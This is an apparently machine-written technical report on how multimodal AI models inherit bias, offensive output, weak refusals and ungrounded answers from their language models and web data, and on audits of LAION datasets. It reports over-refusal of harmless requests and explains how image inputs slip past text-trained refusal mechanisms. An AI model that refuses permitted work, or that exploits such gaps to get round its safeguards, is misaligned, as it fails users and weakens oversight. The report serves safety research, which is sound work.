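# Inherited weaknesses of multimodal AI models: bias, unfiltered text and other faults carried over from language models and web data

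## How a language model is turned into a multimodal system

A multimodal AI model handles more than one kind of input, most often pictures and text. For example, a user can upload a photograph and type a question about it, and the model writes an answer. Developers usually build such a system by taking a trained language model, attaching a second network that already turns pictures into numbers, and training the two together on examples that combine pictures and text. This takes much less computing than building the system from scratch, but the new system starts out with whatever its parts learned earlier, largely from text and images collected automatically from the web. That includes stereotypes, abusive language and fixed expectations about what a picture will show. A weakness is inherited if it comes from one of those parts and remains after the joint training. Other weaknesses arise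 during the joint training, and telling the two kinds apart requires some knowledge of how the parts fit together.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), the system that shows the method most clearly. Half a year later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5. Both are weak compared with the models of 2026, but their code and data are public, and many newer systems use the same design.

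### The image encoder

The image encoder is the network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA takes its encoder from CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a method described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learns from 400 million pairs of images and text found on the internet. The researchers searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and kept up to 20,000 pairs per term. The text that accompanied each picture online serves as its label, so nobody labelled the pictures by hand.

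Training involves two networks, one for images and one for text. In each step they receive a batch of N pairs and produce one vector for every image and one for every text. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Of the N × N possible pairings in the batch, N are real and N² − N are wrong. Training pushes the similarity of the real pairings up and that of the wrong ones down. If $s_{ij}$ stands for the similarity of image *i* and text *j*, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) is

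$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term treats each image as a multiple-choice question with N captions to choose from, and penalises the networks for giving the right caption a low probability. The right-hand term does the same for each caption, with N images to choose from. The temperature τ, which is also learned, controls how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

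This formula does not measure whether a caption is accurate or decent. Learning any regular association between people's appearance and the words in their captions helps lower the loss, even if the association is unfair.

### One picture and one question

LLaVA keeps CLIP's image encoder and discards its text network. The other large part of the system is the base language model, a text-only model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, a chat model made by further training Meta's LLaMA 2 on about 150,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

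The encoder's vectors have the wrong length for the language model, which also hasn't learned to process the values in them. A small trained component, the connector, converts them into vectors the language model can use. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix *W*, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network.

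Suppose a picture shows a chicken with a third leg added in an image editor, and the question is "How many legs does this animal have?" (Vo, Dang and colleagues, *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, 2025). LLaVA-1.5 scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder, which has 24 layers according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the connector then converts each vector into an image token of 5,120 numbers, the length that the language model uses for a word (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The question adds perhaps ten tokens of the same length to these 576.

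The system strings everything together into one sequence and hands it to the language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token, adds the chosen token to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is a product over its tokens:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{picture}, \text{question}, x_{<i})$$

The picture therefore affects the answer only as an added input to a calculation that the language model was performing long before it was given pictures. Text about chickens overwhelmingly describes them as having two legs. If the picture shows a different number, the 576 image tokens have to outweigh that expectation, which researchers call a language prior.

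### The two training stages

Stage 1 trains only the connector. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning their weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) do not change. For the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 captioned images filtered from a public collection. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-caption pairs. The system receives an image and a request to describe it briefly, and training adjusts *W* to make the original caption more probable.

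In stage 2, training updates the connector and the language model while the encoder stays frozen. The training examples are now requests paired with good answers. For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 generated 158,000 of these examples without receiving the images. It worked from captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, and wrote its answers as if it were looking at the scene. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues enlarged the mixture to 665,000 examples, adding questions from academic datasets and 40,000 ChatGPT conversations without images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this stage and little of it to the architecture.

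| Part of LLaVA-1.5 | Earlier training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder (CLIP) | 400 million image-text pairs from the web | frozen | frozen |
| Connector | none | changes | changes |
| Base language model (Vicuna) | text largely from the web, then shared ChatGPT conversations | frozen | changes |

The two stages together took about 26 hours on eight graphics processors. Training the component models took far more computation, so most of what the finished weights encode was learned before the models were joined.

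Safety tuning, which is meant to make a model decline harmful requests, normally happens before any of this. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* that developers usually start from a language model that has already had it. The amount of safety tuning varies. LLaMA-2-Chat went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, whereas Vicuna was only trained to imitate example conversations. None of the datasets listed in the LLaVA-1.5 mixture was made for safety. Developers can add safety examples in stage 2 or in a separate round of tuning afterwards, and Zong and colleagues tried both.

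### Frozen, fine-tuned or trained together

Retraining the language model, as LLaVA does, is one of several options. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023) kept theirs frozen in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*. They connected a CLIP encoder to a language model of 6.7 billion parameters and trained only three linear layers and the vector for one new token, leaving 97% of all weights unchanged. Given only text, such a system computes essentially what its base model did, so it inherits any fault in the base model's text. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer, related design. Its developers inserted 12 new layers among the 36 of an existing language model. Image information enters only through these new layers, and their gates start at zero, so the language model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

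Where the language model does change, it can change in full or through LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original weight matrix *W* and learns a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *B* is a tall, thin matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank *r* of 16, the correction has 131,072 numbers to learn, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. *Read Before You Use* (2026) used that rank to adapt the language model inside Qwen3-VL, a system from Alibaba, and froze the system's encoder and connector. *SVIT* (2023) describes LLaVA-type systems trained by either method, with the connector also trained in both cases.

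The remaining design, native multimodal pre-training, does not start from a finished language model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines it as training a single network from scratch on sequences that interleave image patches with text, where the loss is computed only on the text tokens. It is also called early fusion, in contrast to LLaVA's late fusion. A model trained this way has no base model to inherit from, but it still learns from web data. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) has no pretrained encoder, yet it learned from 250 billion text tokens, drawn from web pages and other sources, and from a multimodal set that included web-crawled image-text pairs. Vo and colleagues suggest that models of both designs may take strong biases from text.

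The stage of training at which images are added affects how well a multimodal system handles both text and images. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) varied this stage in systems built around language models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. With the total amount of data fixed, adding images early protected performance on text, while adding them late favoured performance on images. The damage to text from adding images late stayed about the same as models grew, but the advantage on images shrank with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large kept half of it. When the continued training used only captions, with no plain text, the text abilities collapsed. Fine-tuning on images can evidently destroy some of what the language model knew, so any claim about what survives fine-tuning has to take this loss into account.

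### What current models use

Late fusion on the LLaVA pattern remains common. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that uses a two-layer connector to join an existing encoder, trained on image-text pairs, to a Qwen3 language model. Training first updated only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, and then all the weights, including the encoder's, on about 2.1 trillion more, with plain text mixed in to preserve language ability. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system that connects an existing encoder to Qwen3-8B.

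*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes joining separately trained parts as a prevailing method but says the field is moving towards early fusion. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement of February 2026 describes the model as natively multimodal. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) puts two closed systems, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, in the same class, though both have since been superseded.

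A model labelled "native" may still have been built from a language model, so the label is a weaker guide to what a model inherits than the weights its training began with. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, calls its Kimi K2.5 native, but according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) it was built by training an existing language model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), subtitled as a step toward a native model, also lists a language-only base model, along with an encoder whose training used 8 billion image-text pairs. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) surveyed models with public architectures and found that a dedicated image encoder is still the most common design, used in Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 among others, while Qwen3.6 treats all its inputs as one stream.

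### Four kinds of fault, and what counts as inheriting one

Four kinds of fault recur in research on these systems. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes, ranks or serves groups of people, such as labeling a woman in a white coat "nurse" and a man in one "doctor". Offensive text means slurs, insults or sexual remarks in a caption or an answer. A model with weak refusals complies with harmful requests it should decline. Finally, some answers are not based on the picture. Vo and colleagues found that five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about unaltered pictures of familiar things, but averaged 17% accuracy when asked to count in altered ones, such as a picture of a three-legged chicken.

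The usual measure for refusals is the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Papers tend to call it the attack success rate, even when the test is a plain request. Zong and colleagues counted a request as answered unless the reply contained one of a list of stock refusal phrases. This method is easy to run but somewhat crude, since it counts a refusal in unusual words as an unsafe answer, and they checked the results with a classifier model. The rate also means little alone, because a model that declined everything would get the best possible score, zero. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they look harmful. The test set XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words. A good model will explain how to shoot a photo, for example, but not how to shoot a person.

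Zong and colleagues put the same text-only XSTest questions to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and to LLaVA-1.5, which is built on it. The share of unsafe questions answered rose from 9.5% with Vicuna to 26.5% with LLaVA-1.5, while the share of safe questions refused fell from 26% to about 9%. Most of the 26.5% therefore appeared after Vicuna was made multimodal, though someone who had tested only LLaVA-1.5 might have attributed all of it to Vicuna.

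A false description of a picture could come from patterns the language model learned from text, from the image encoder, from errors in the training examples that GPT-4 wrote without seeing the images, or from something else. Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 described far fewer things that weren't in the picture (hallucinations) when it received images at higher resolution. They suggest that a model learns to make up details when its training descriptions include details too fine to make out at its input resolution.

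Comparing a multimodal system with its base model, as Zong and colleagues did, works only for text, because the base model cannot process images. Even if both show the same fault, it may not have been inherited. The fine-tuning data often comes from the web or from another language model, and could have taught the system the same stereotype again after the system had lost it. A stronger test of inheritance is to replace one pretrained part with another, keep the rest of the training recipe the same, and check whether the fault in the finished system changes.

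## Three accounts of where the faults come from

Researchers disagree about how much replacing a pretrained part would change. Many developers trace the faults to web data and the pretrained parts, so they expect a better part to give a better system. Others think joint training causes most of the faults, in which case the last examples a model was trained on matter more than the model it started from. A third group, working mainly on refusals, holds that the base model's safeguards survive joint training but do not activate when the harmful content is in an image. This report calls these the upstream, fine-tuning and image-input accounts.

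### The upstream account

The upstream account is easiest to state for systems whose language model stays frozen. *BLIP-2* (2023) describes one such system, which places a small trainable network between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. In the largest version, that network has 108 million of the system's 12.1 billion weights. The paper lists offensive language, social bias and leaks of private information as risks that the system inherits from its language model "due to the use of frozen models". It suggests steering the output with instructions and training on data filtered to remove harmful content.

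Koh and colleagues wrote much the same about FROMAGe, their own mostly frozen system. They were not surprised that it shared the problems of text-only models, including repetitive answers, ignored instructions and a risk of toxic content. But because the system is modular, they noted, a developer can reduce harmful output by replacing its language model with a better one, such as one tuned with human feedback. FROMAGe can also reply with pictures retrieved from a fixed collection, and Koh and colleagues named bias in the training and retrieval data as a further problem that a new language model would not solve.

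The same reasoning applies to answers about pictures. A frozen language model keeps its weights, so it can still produce any insult or stereotype it could produce before. Training the connector changes only the image tokens the model receives, and therefore how often a given fault appears.

In *LMEye*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) also froze the language model to avoid weakening its performance on text. They warned that their system might generate offensive or discriminatory output, and attributed this to biases in the training data or to the language model itself. The distinction matters in practice because filtering the training data would help with the first cause and replacing the model would help with the second.

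LLaVA is a harder case for the upstream account, because its second training stage changes the language model's weights. Liu and colleagues nevertheless warned that bias could pass into LLaVA from both CLIP and the language model, and they described ungrounded answers as a weakness it shares with text-only models. Their precautions were a filter that screened what users typed and another that blocked sexual or otherwise harmful images; neither changed the model's weights. *Yo'LLaVA* (2024) and *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) repeat the warning about bias almost word for word, without adding evidence. All these statements are plausible hypotheses from people who know their systems well, but none comes with a measurement that compares the finished system with its parts.

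Some supporters of this account trace the faults further back, to the data. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary tests showing that CLIP can inherit biases known from earlier computer vision systems. CLIP did not take its weights from those systems, so the most likely common source is the kind of data they were all trained on. If so, a new encoder will help only if it was trained on better data.

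The upstream account would be much weaker if a set of encoders showed bias unrelated to the make-up of their training data, or if a fault stayed the same after developers swapped the pretrained parts.

### The fine-tuning account

Koh and colleagues' results support freezing the language model. When they let its weights change in a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the system fitted its training captions better, but the share of questions about an image for which it ranked the right reply first fell from 14.6% to 1.0%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned earlier. According to the fine-tuning account, a model loses its safeguards in the same way.

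Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the answers in its training examples. If nearly every example pairs a request with a helpful answer, the training rarely rewards refusal, and the model becomes more likely to answer any request. That would fit Zong and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-1.5 refused fewer questions than Vicuna, both harmful ones and ones that only sounded harmful.

The account has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, bad examples in the training data cause the trouble. Zong and colleagues found harmful material in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, much of which other language models had generated, and they hold it partly responsible. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, argue for the stronger version, that the training lowers safety even after developers have filtered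 out unsafe text and images. They connect the loss with layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2-Chat, which earlier research had found important for recognising and declining harmful requests. They also argue that safety tuning and vision-language fine-tuning change a model in divergent ways, so doing both at once does neither well. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the claim to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user.

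The remedies follow from the version one accepts. If bad examples are to blame, developers should clean the data. Zong and colleagues go further and recommend adding safety examples. Lee and colleagues tried freezing the safety-related layers, but their preferred remedy is weight merging. They trained one copy of the system further on safety examples and another on conversations about images, and then took a weighted average of the two sets of weights, $\theta_{\text{safety}}$ and $\theta_{\text{visual}}$:

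$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{visual}}$$

A larger α gives a safer model that is worse at visual tasks. They settled on 0.4.

Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues make this case for refusals. For offensive output, *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes a parallel in image generators that relearn content their developers had suppressed after the models are fine-tuned further. Extending the account to social bias is more speculative. New examples might overwrite a stereotype or teach one the base model lacked, but only if they are relevant to it. A thousand captions that call women in white coats doctors could change what a model calls the next one, but the same number of questions about road signs probably would not.

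It would count against the account if models refused typed requests as often after fine-tuning as before. For bias, the account would fail if the biases of finished systems built on different base models were closer to those of their base models than to those in the fine-tuning examples they shared.

### The image-input account

Base models also pass on useful behaviour. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that multimodal systems typically get their safety from the base language model, with little safety training of their own. This raises the question of why the inherited safeguard works so poorly on pictures.

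In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation of why safeguards against harmful text can fail on images. The systems they tested still refused harmful text almost as reliably after joint training on pictures and words, but the safeguard did not carry over to pictures with the same meaning. Joint training is meant to prevent this by bringing pictures and words into a common space. The researchers attribute the failure to a difference in hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the language model passes to the next. Certain layers trigger a refusal when they receive the hidden states of harmful text. The hidden states of a picture lie some distance from those of a text with the same meaning, a separation known as the modality gap, so these layers fail to detect the harm.

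Later work describes the safeguard geometrically. D'Incà and colleagues average a layer's hidden states over text requests that the model refuses, do the same for requests it accepts, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}$$

The result is a refusal direction, *d*. In simplified form, an input's score is how far its hidden state *h* lies along that direction, $s(h) = h \cdot d / \lVert d \rVert$. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add a refusal boundary, a threshold beyond which the model becomes much more likely to refuse. Harmful text lands beyond the boundary, while most harmful inputs with pictures fall short of it. Zhang and colleagues call the developers' problem "reactivation" if the safeguard is intact and "rebuilding" if it is broken. They argue for reactivation, because pushing a multimodal input across the boundary found with text makes the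 model refuse, even when the input is harmless.

Supporters of this account differ on where the problem with images arises. D'Incà and colleagues found that images of all kinds, even harmless ones, lie far along the refusal direction, so it separates safe from unsafe poorly until what all images have in common is subtracted. They estimate that common part from randomly coloured images, then strengthen refusal along the direction without further training. Zhang and colleagues train the model briefly to move unsafe inputs past the boundary. Xu and colleagues intervene earlier, during joint training, using related texts to guide each image's hidden states towards those of words. All three remedies are attractive because they need little or no visual safety data, which is hard to collect.

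A working refusal mechanism helps little if the model does not recognise that a picture is dangerous. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, sorted failures by hand and found that the model sometimes missed a weapon and sometimes recognised it but raised no safety concern. They argue that existing reactivation methods fall short in such cases, though their own remedy still takes its signal from harmful text. The evidence against the account would be stronger if models refused clearly fewer harmful typed requests, or if they kept answering after researchers had brought the hidden states of pictures and text together.

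### What each account predicts

The table's entries for refusals come from the researchers who hold each account. The developers quoted above also apply the upstream account to bias, offensive text and ungrounded answers. Most other entries under fine-tuning and image input extend that account's reasoning to faults that its supporters did not study.

| Fault | Upstream | Fine-tuning | Image input |
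|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | More skewed web data gives a more biased encoder, and a new encoder or language model changes the system's bias | Bias follows the fine-tuning examples, whatever the base model was like | The system avoids stereotypes about people in written descriptions but not about people in photographs |
| Offensive text | Slurs the base model produces also turn up in captions, and filtering its training data reduces them | Clean examples reduce offensive language, and poor ones bring back what developers had suppressed | The system declines to repeat typed abuse but describes an abusive picture in the same terms |
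| Weak refusals | A base model with better safety tuning gives a safer system | Refusals of typed requests weaken, even if the base model's were strong | Refusals of typed requests hold, and fail when the picture carries the harm |
| Answers not based on the picture | Errors follow what text makes likely, such as two legs on every chicken, and change with the language model | Examples that mention invisible details teach the model to invent, and better examples reduce this | The language model makes poor use of image tokens, and closer alignment with text helps |

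A single account need not explain all four rows. A model picks up a stereotype about nurses from patterns repeated across a huge number of web pages, whereas a chat model learns to refuse late in training and from far fewer examples. *Safety Alignment Backfires* also cites research that found the safety-critical parts of a language model to be sparse. Fine-tuning could therefore remove refusals but leave most stereotypes in place. The upstream account would then explain the bias, and the fine-tuning account would explain the loss of refusals.

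Ungrounded answers may also have a mixed cause. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that language dominates the weight updates when a model learns from text and images together, while the visual features adapt too little. The language model's advantage is inherited from its earlier training, but the poor adaptation happens during the joint training. As a result, the image input has less influence than it should.

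Even for refusals alone, two accounts can be true together. Let $U_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's unsafe-answer rate on typed requests, $U_{\text{text}}$ the finished system's rate on the same requests, and $U_{\text{image}}$ its rate when a picture carries the harmful part. Then

$$U_{\text{image}} - U_{\text{base}} = (U_{\text{text}} - U_{\text{base}}) + (U_{\text{image}} - U_{\text{text}}).$$

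Suppose the three rates are 10%, 30% and 90%. Of the 80-point rise, 20 points appeared on typed requests after the joint training, as the fine-tuning account predicts. The other 60 appeared only with pictures, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why. The model may have a safeguard that pictures don't trigger, or it may never have learned to recognize the danger in such pictures.

### Where the accounts part

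The upstream account depends first on whether an encoder's training data predict its bias. If encoders trained on more skewed data are reliably more biased, curating web data is a sensible remedy. If size or training method predicts bias better, encoders may still pass their bias on to the models built on them, but cleaning the data would help less than the developers suggest.

Whether bias survives fine-tuning also helps distinguish these accounts. When developers fine-tune differently biased base models on the same examples, the finished systems should still differ in bias if the upstream account is right, but become more alike if the fine-tuning account is right.

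Proponents of the fine-tuning account disagree about whether clean data keep refusals intact. Zong and colleagues found that removing harmful examples restored only part of the lost safety, and Lee and colleagues saw a large loss even with filtered data. If the filters caught most of the harmful material, both results favour the stronger version of the account, in which fine-tuning weakens refusals even when the data are clean. In that case, cleaning the data will not be enough, and developers will have to add safety training.

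The sharpest disagreement is over whether safeguards are lost or dormant. Xu and colleagues found refusals of harmful text almost unchanged after joint training, while Zong and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found them clearly weaker. Both findings may be correct, because the studies used mostly different systems and different tests. Xu and colleagues asked models to describe harmful content, while the others gave them harmful requests. The answer affects how much work a repair takes. Developers can reactivate a dormant safeguard by adjusting how the model represents pictures, with little or no new safety data, but they have to retrain a lost one after the parts are joined.

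## Whether web-crawled data sets the bias of encoders trained on it

The upstream account predicts that an encoder's training data determine its bias. Outsiders can't check this for the original CLIP, because OpenAI kept its 400 million image-text pairs private. Most researchers instead study LAION-400M, which the nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) released in 2021 as an open substitute. It has about 414 million pairs, each a link to an image and its alt text, the description websites supply for people who can't see the image. LAION took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and later released larger sets, including LAION-2B-en, with about two billion English pairs, and LAION-5B, with more than five billion. The open-source project OpenCLIP offers CLIP-type encoders trained on several of these sets, so anyone can compare a dataset with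 the models trained on it.

### What auditors found in the data

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into a search page for LAION-400M soon after its release. Words with even a weak link to women, such as "aunty" or "Latina", returned pornographic images, some showing sexual violence. The search tool might have favoured such images, so the researchers also counted captions. "Latina" appeared in 37,769 captions, and in 28% of those pairs the caption or link also contained a word such as "porn" or "sex". For "Desi", a word for South Asian people, the share was 34% of 34,516. The count is crude, because the word list included "hot" and "adult", but LAION had put the unsafe share of the whole dataset below 1%. LAION had used CLIP to assign safety tags from the images, and only 164 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" pairs were tagged as unsafe, while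 9,327 were tagged as unlikely to be unsafe.

Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech classifier over 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It rated 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second as probably hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people. The exact rates depend on the classifier, which gave a partisan headline about immigration and taxes a hatefulness score of 0.90 out of 1, but the difference between the datasets is too large to be due to chance in sampling. Applied to the full datasets, the rates imply about 1.2 million such captions in LAION-400M and around 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

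The gravest finding is that LAION-5B contained images of child abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* (2023) reports that researchers identified "hundreds of known images" by comparing digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with databases of known abuse material, without viewing the images. DailyAI's news article *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) put the number of suspected images at more than 3,200, of which over 1,000 were later confirmed. Fortune (2023) reported that LAION took its datasets offline.

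Web collections also contain private information. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hong and colleagues (2025) identified sensitive personal data in CommonPool, an unfiltered collection of up to 12.8 billion pairs.

Illegal images and hateful captions are strong reasons not to distribute such datasets as they are, but they explain little about an encoder's social bias. A few thousand illegal images among five billion image-text pairs, or three hateful captions in a thousand, have a small effect on training. If the data cause the bias, most of it probably comes from ordinary pairs that nobody would flag, such as hundreds of thousands of captioned photographs in which the nurse is a woman.

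### Why the similarity filter lets such pairs through

LAION filtered its data by running each image and caption through OpenAI's CLIP and dropping the pair if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.3. This removes pairs whose captions are unrelated to their images, such as file names and advertising text. But a pornographic image with an accurate pornographic caption should pass easily.

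The filter can also favour a prejudiced caption over a fair one. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions of their own. CLIP gave "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" a score of 0.28, so LAION would have dropped it. The other caption, which called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit", scored 0.31 and would have stayed. The example shows that such errors can happen, but not how often.

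For LAION-2B-en, LAION lowered the cut-off to 0.28. Birhane and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the higher rate of hateful captions in the larger set: this lower cut-off, and a move to poorer parts of Common Crawl. They also checked LAION's separate safety score, which a classifier computes from the image alone. Of the pairs marked unsafe, about 6% had captions that the hate-speech classifier rated as hateful. Of the pairs that passed, 0.24% did, and some of those combined an inoffensive picture with text about sexual violence against women, which an image filter can't catch.

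Filtering with CLIP may also pass on some of that model's associations. An encoder trained on LAION-400M starts from random weights, but it learns from pairs selected using OpenAI's CLIP.

### Linking captions to an encoder's bias

Until recently, nobody could compare the skew of a whole web dataset with the skew of a model trained on it, because no one had recorded who appears in the images. Girrbach and colleagues recorded this for the 376 million LAION-400M pairs whose images were still online in September 2022. An object detector drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender is hard to judge at that size, and kept about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. A person checked 200 images and found that the boxes were entirely right in 82.5%, while 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person and 7.5% lacked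 a box for someone.

To label gender, the researchers had three multimodal models classify a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 of these, nearly all given the same label by all three models, and used them to train a faster classifier for the rest. It matched the models' labels on 97% of held-out boxes and human labels on 90% to 95% of images in two other datasets. For race and ethnicity, they used a similar procedure with seven categories, starting from images whose captions contained related words such as country names. All the labels describe how a person looks to an observer, which may differ from how that person identifies.

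Two people then labelled 648 of the images independently. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For race and ethnicity, agreement averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the people, and was only 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agrees with a person about as well as a second person would, but the categories themselves have unclear boundaries. The classifier never confused a man with a woman, but it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to a mostly hidden person when people chose "unclear".

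Men account for 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. White people account for about 28%, four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes have no clear racial or ethnic label. Girrbach and colleagues found that in images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than usual, Black people's 51% higher and Middle Eastern people's 206% higher, or about three times the usual level. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

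The central test is whether such skews predict a model's associations. For gender, the researchers used lists of social categories, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and kept the roughly 2,600 that appear at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they took all captions that contain the word and are paired with images showing only women or only men, then calculated the proportion showing women. If 200 such captions mention sailors and 30 of the images show women, the score for "sailor" is 0.15.

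They measured the encoder's lean separately. For a category *c*, a set *F* of pictures of women and a set *M* of pictures of men, it is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{sd}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

A positive *d* means that the encoder places the word closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men. Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to *d* against the proportion of women in the data. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in *d* between categories that the line accounts for. With the longer list of categories, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures of women and men they used, and was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. The pattern held across 12 encoders, though it was weaker for the shorter list, which includes many general adjectives.

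They ran a similar test on two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by asking for 100 pictures of each category and counting the women. R² was 0.64 and 0.63. Overall, the paper reports that a linear fit predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

### What the fit leaves open

This is the best evidence so far that gender bias in an encoder follows the make-up of its data, since it covers thousands of categories and coincidence is therefore relatively unlikely. R² describes how well the data predict differences between categories, for example that "nurse" leans further towards women than "sailor" does. It does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60% to 70% of the bias. If a model doubled every one of these leans, R² would stay the same, so it can't show whether training amplifies, reproduces or softens the skew in the data.

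A shared cause could also produce part of the fit. Most web collections probably show far more women among nurses than among sailors, because the world does and because people post pictures that match their expectations. LAION-400M's proportions might then predict the bias of an encoder trained on quite different web pages almost as well. The Stable Diffusion result is some evidence for this, because those models learned from subsets of LAION-5B, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted their bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two collections to be similar. Applying the same counts to encoders trained on other data would be a useful test. An equally good fit would show that web data in general carry these associations, but not that LAION-400M in particular caused them.

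The labels could also inflate the fit a little, because the models that supplied them were trained on web data too. If those models label a half-hidden figure as a woman because of a nurse's uniform, the dataset will look more stereotyped than it is. The human check suggests that this effect is small.

Some of the unexplained 30% to 40% is measurement noise, and some may come from indirect associations. A word that rarely appears beside pictures of women may still lean female because it often appears with other words that do. Fitting curves instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. The test was inconclusive for race and ethnicity because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The study therefore does not show how strongly the well-documented link in the captions between Middle Eastern people and crime carries over into a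 model.

### Comparing encoders trained on different data

Another approach is to compare many trained encoders and see which of their features correlate with more bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) did this in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* for 131 CLIP-type models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. They used 26 association tests, each measuring how much closer a model places one group than another to pleasant words or images, in standard deviations. They then ran a regression on all 3,406 results to estimate the separate contributions of dataset origin, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters.

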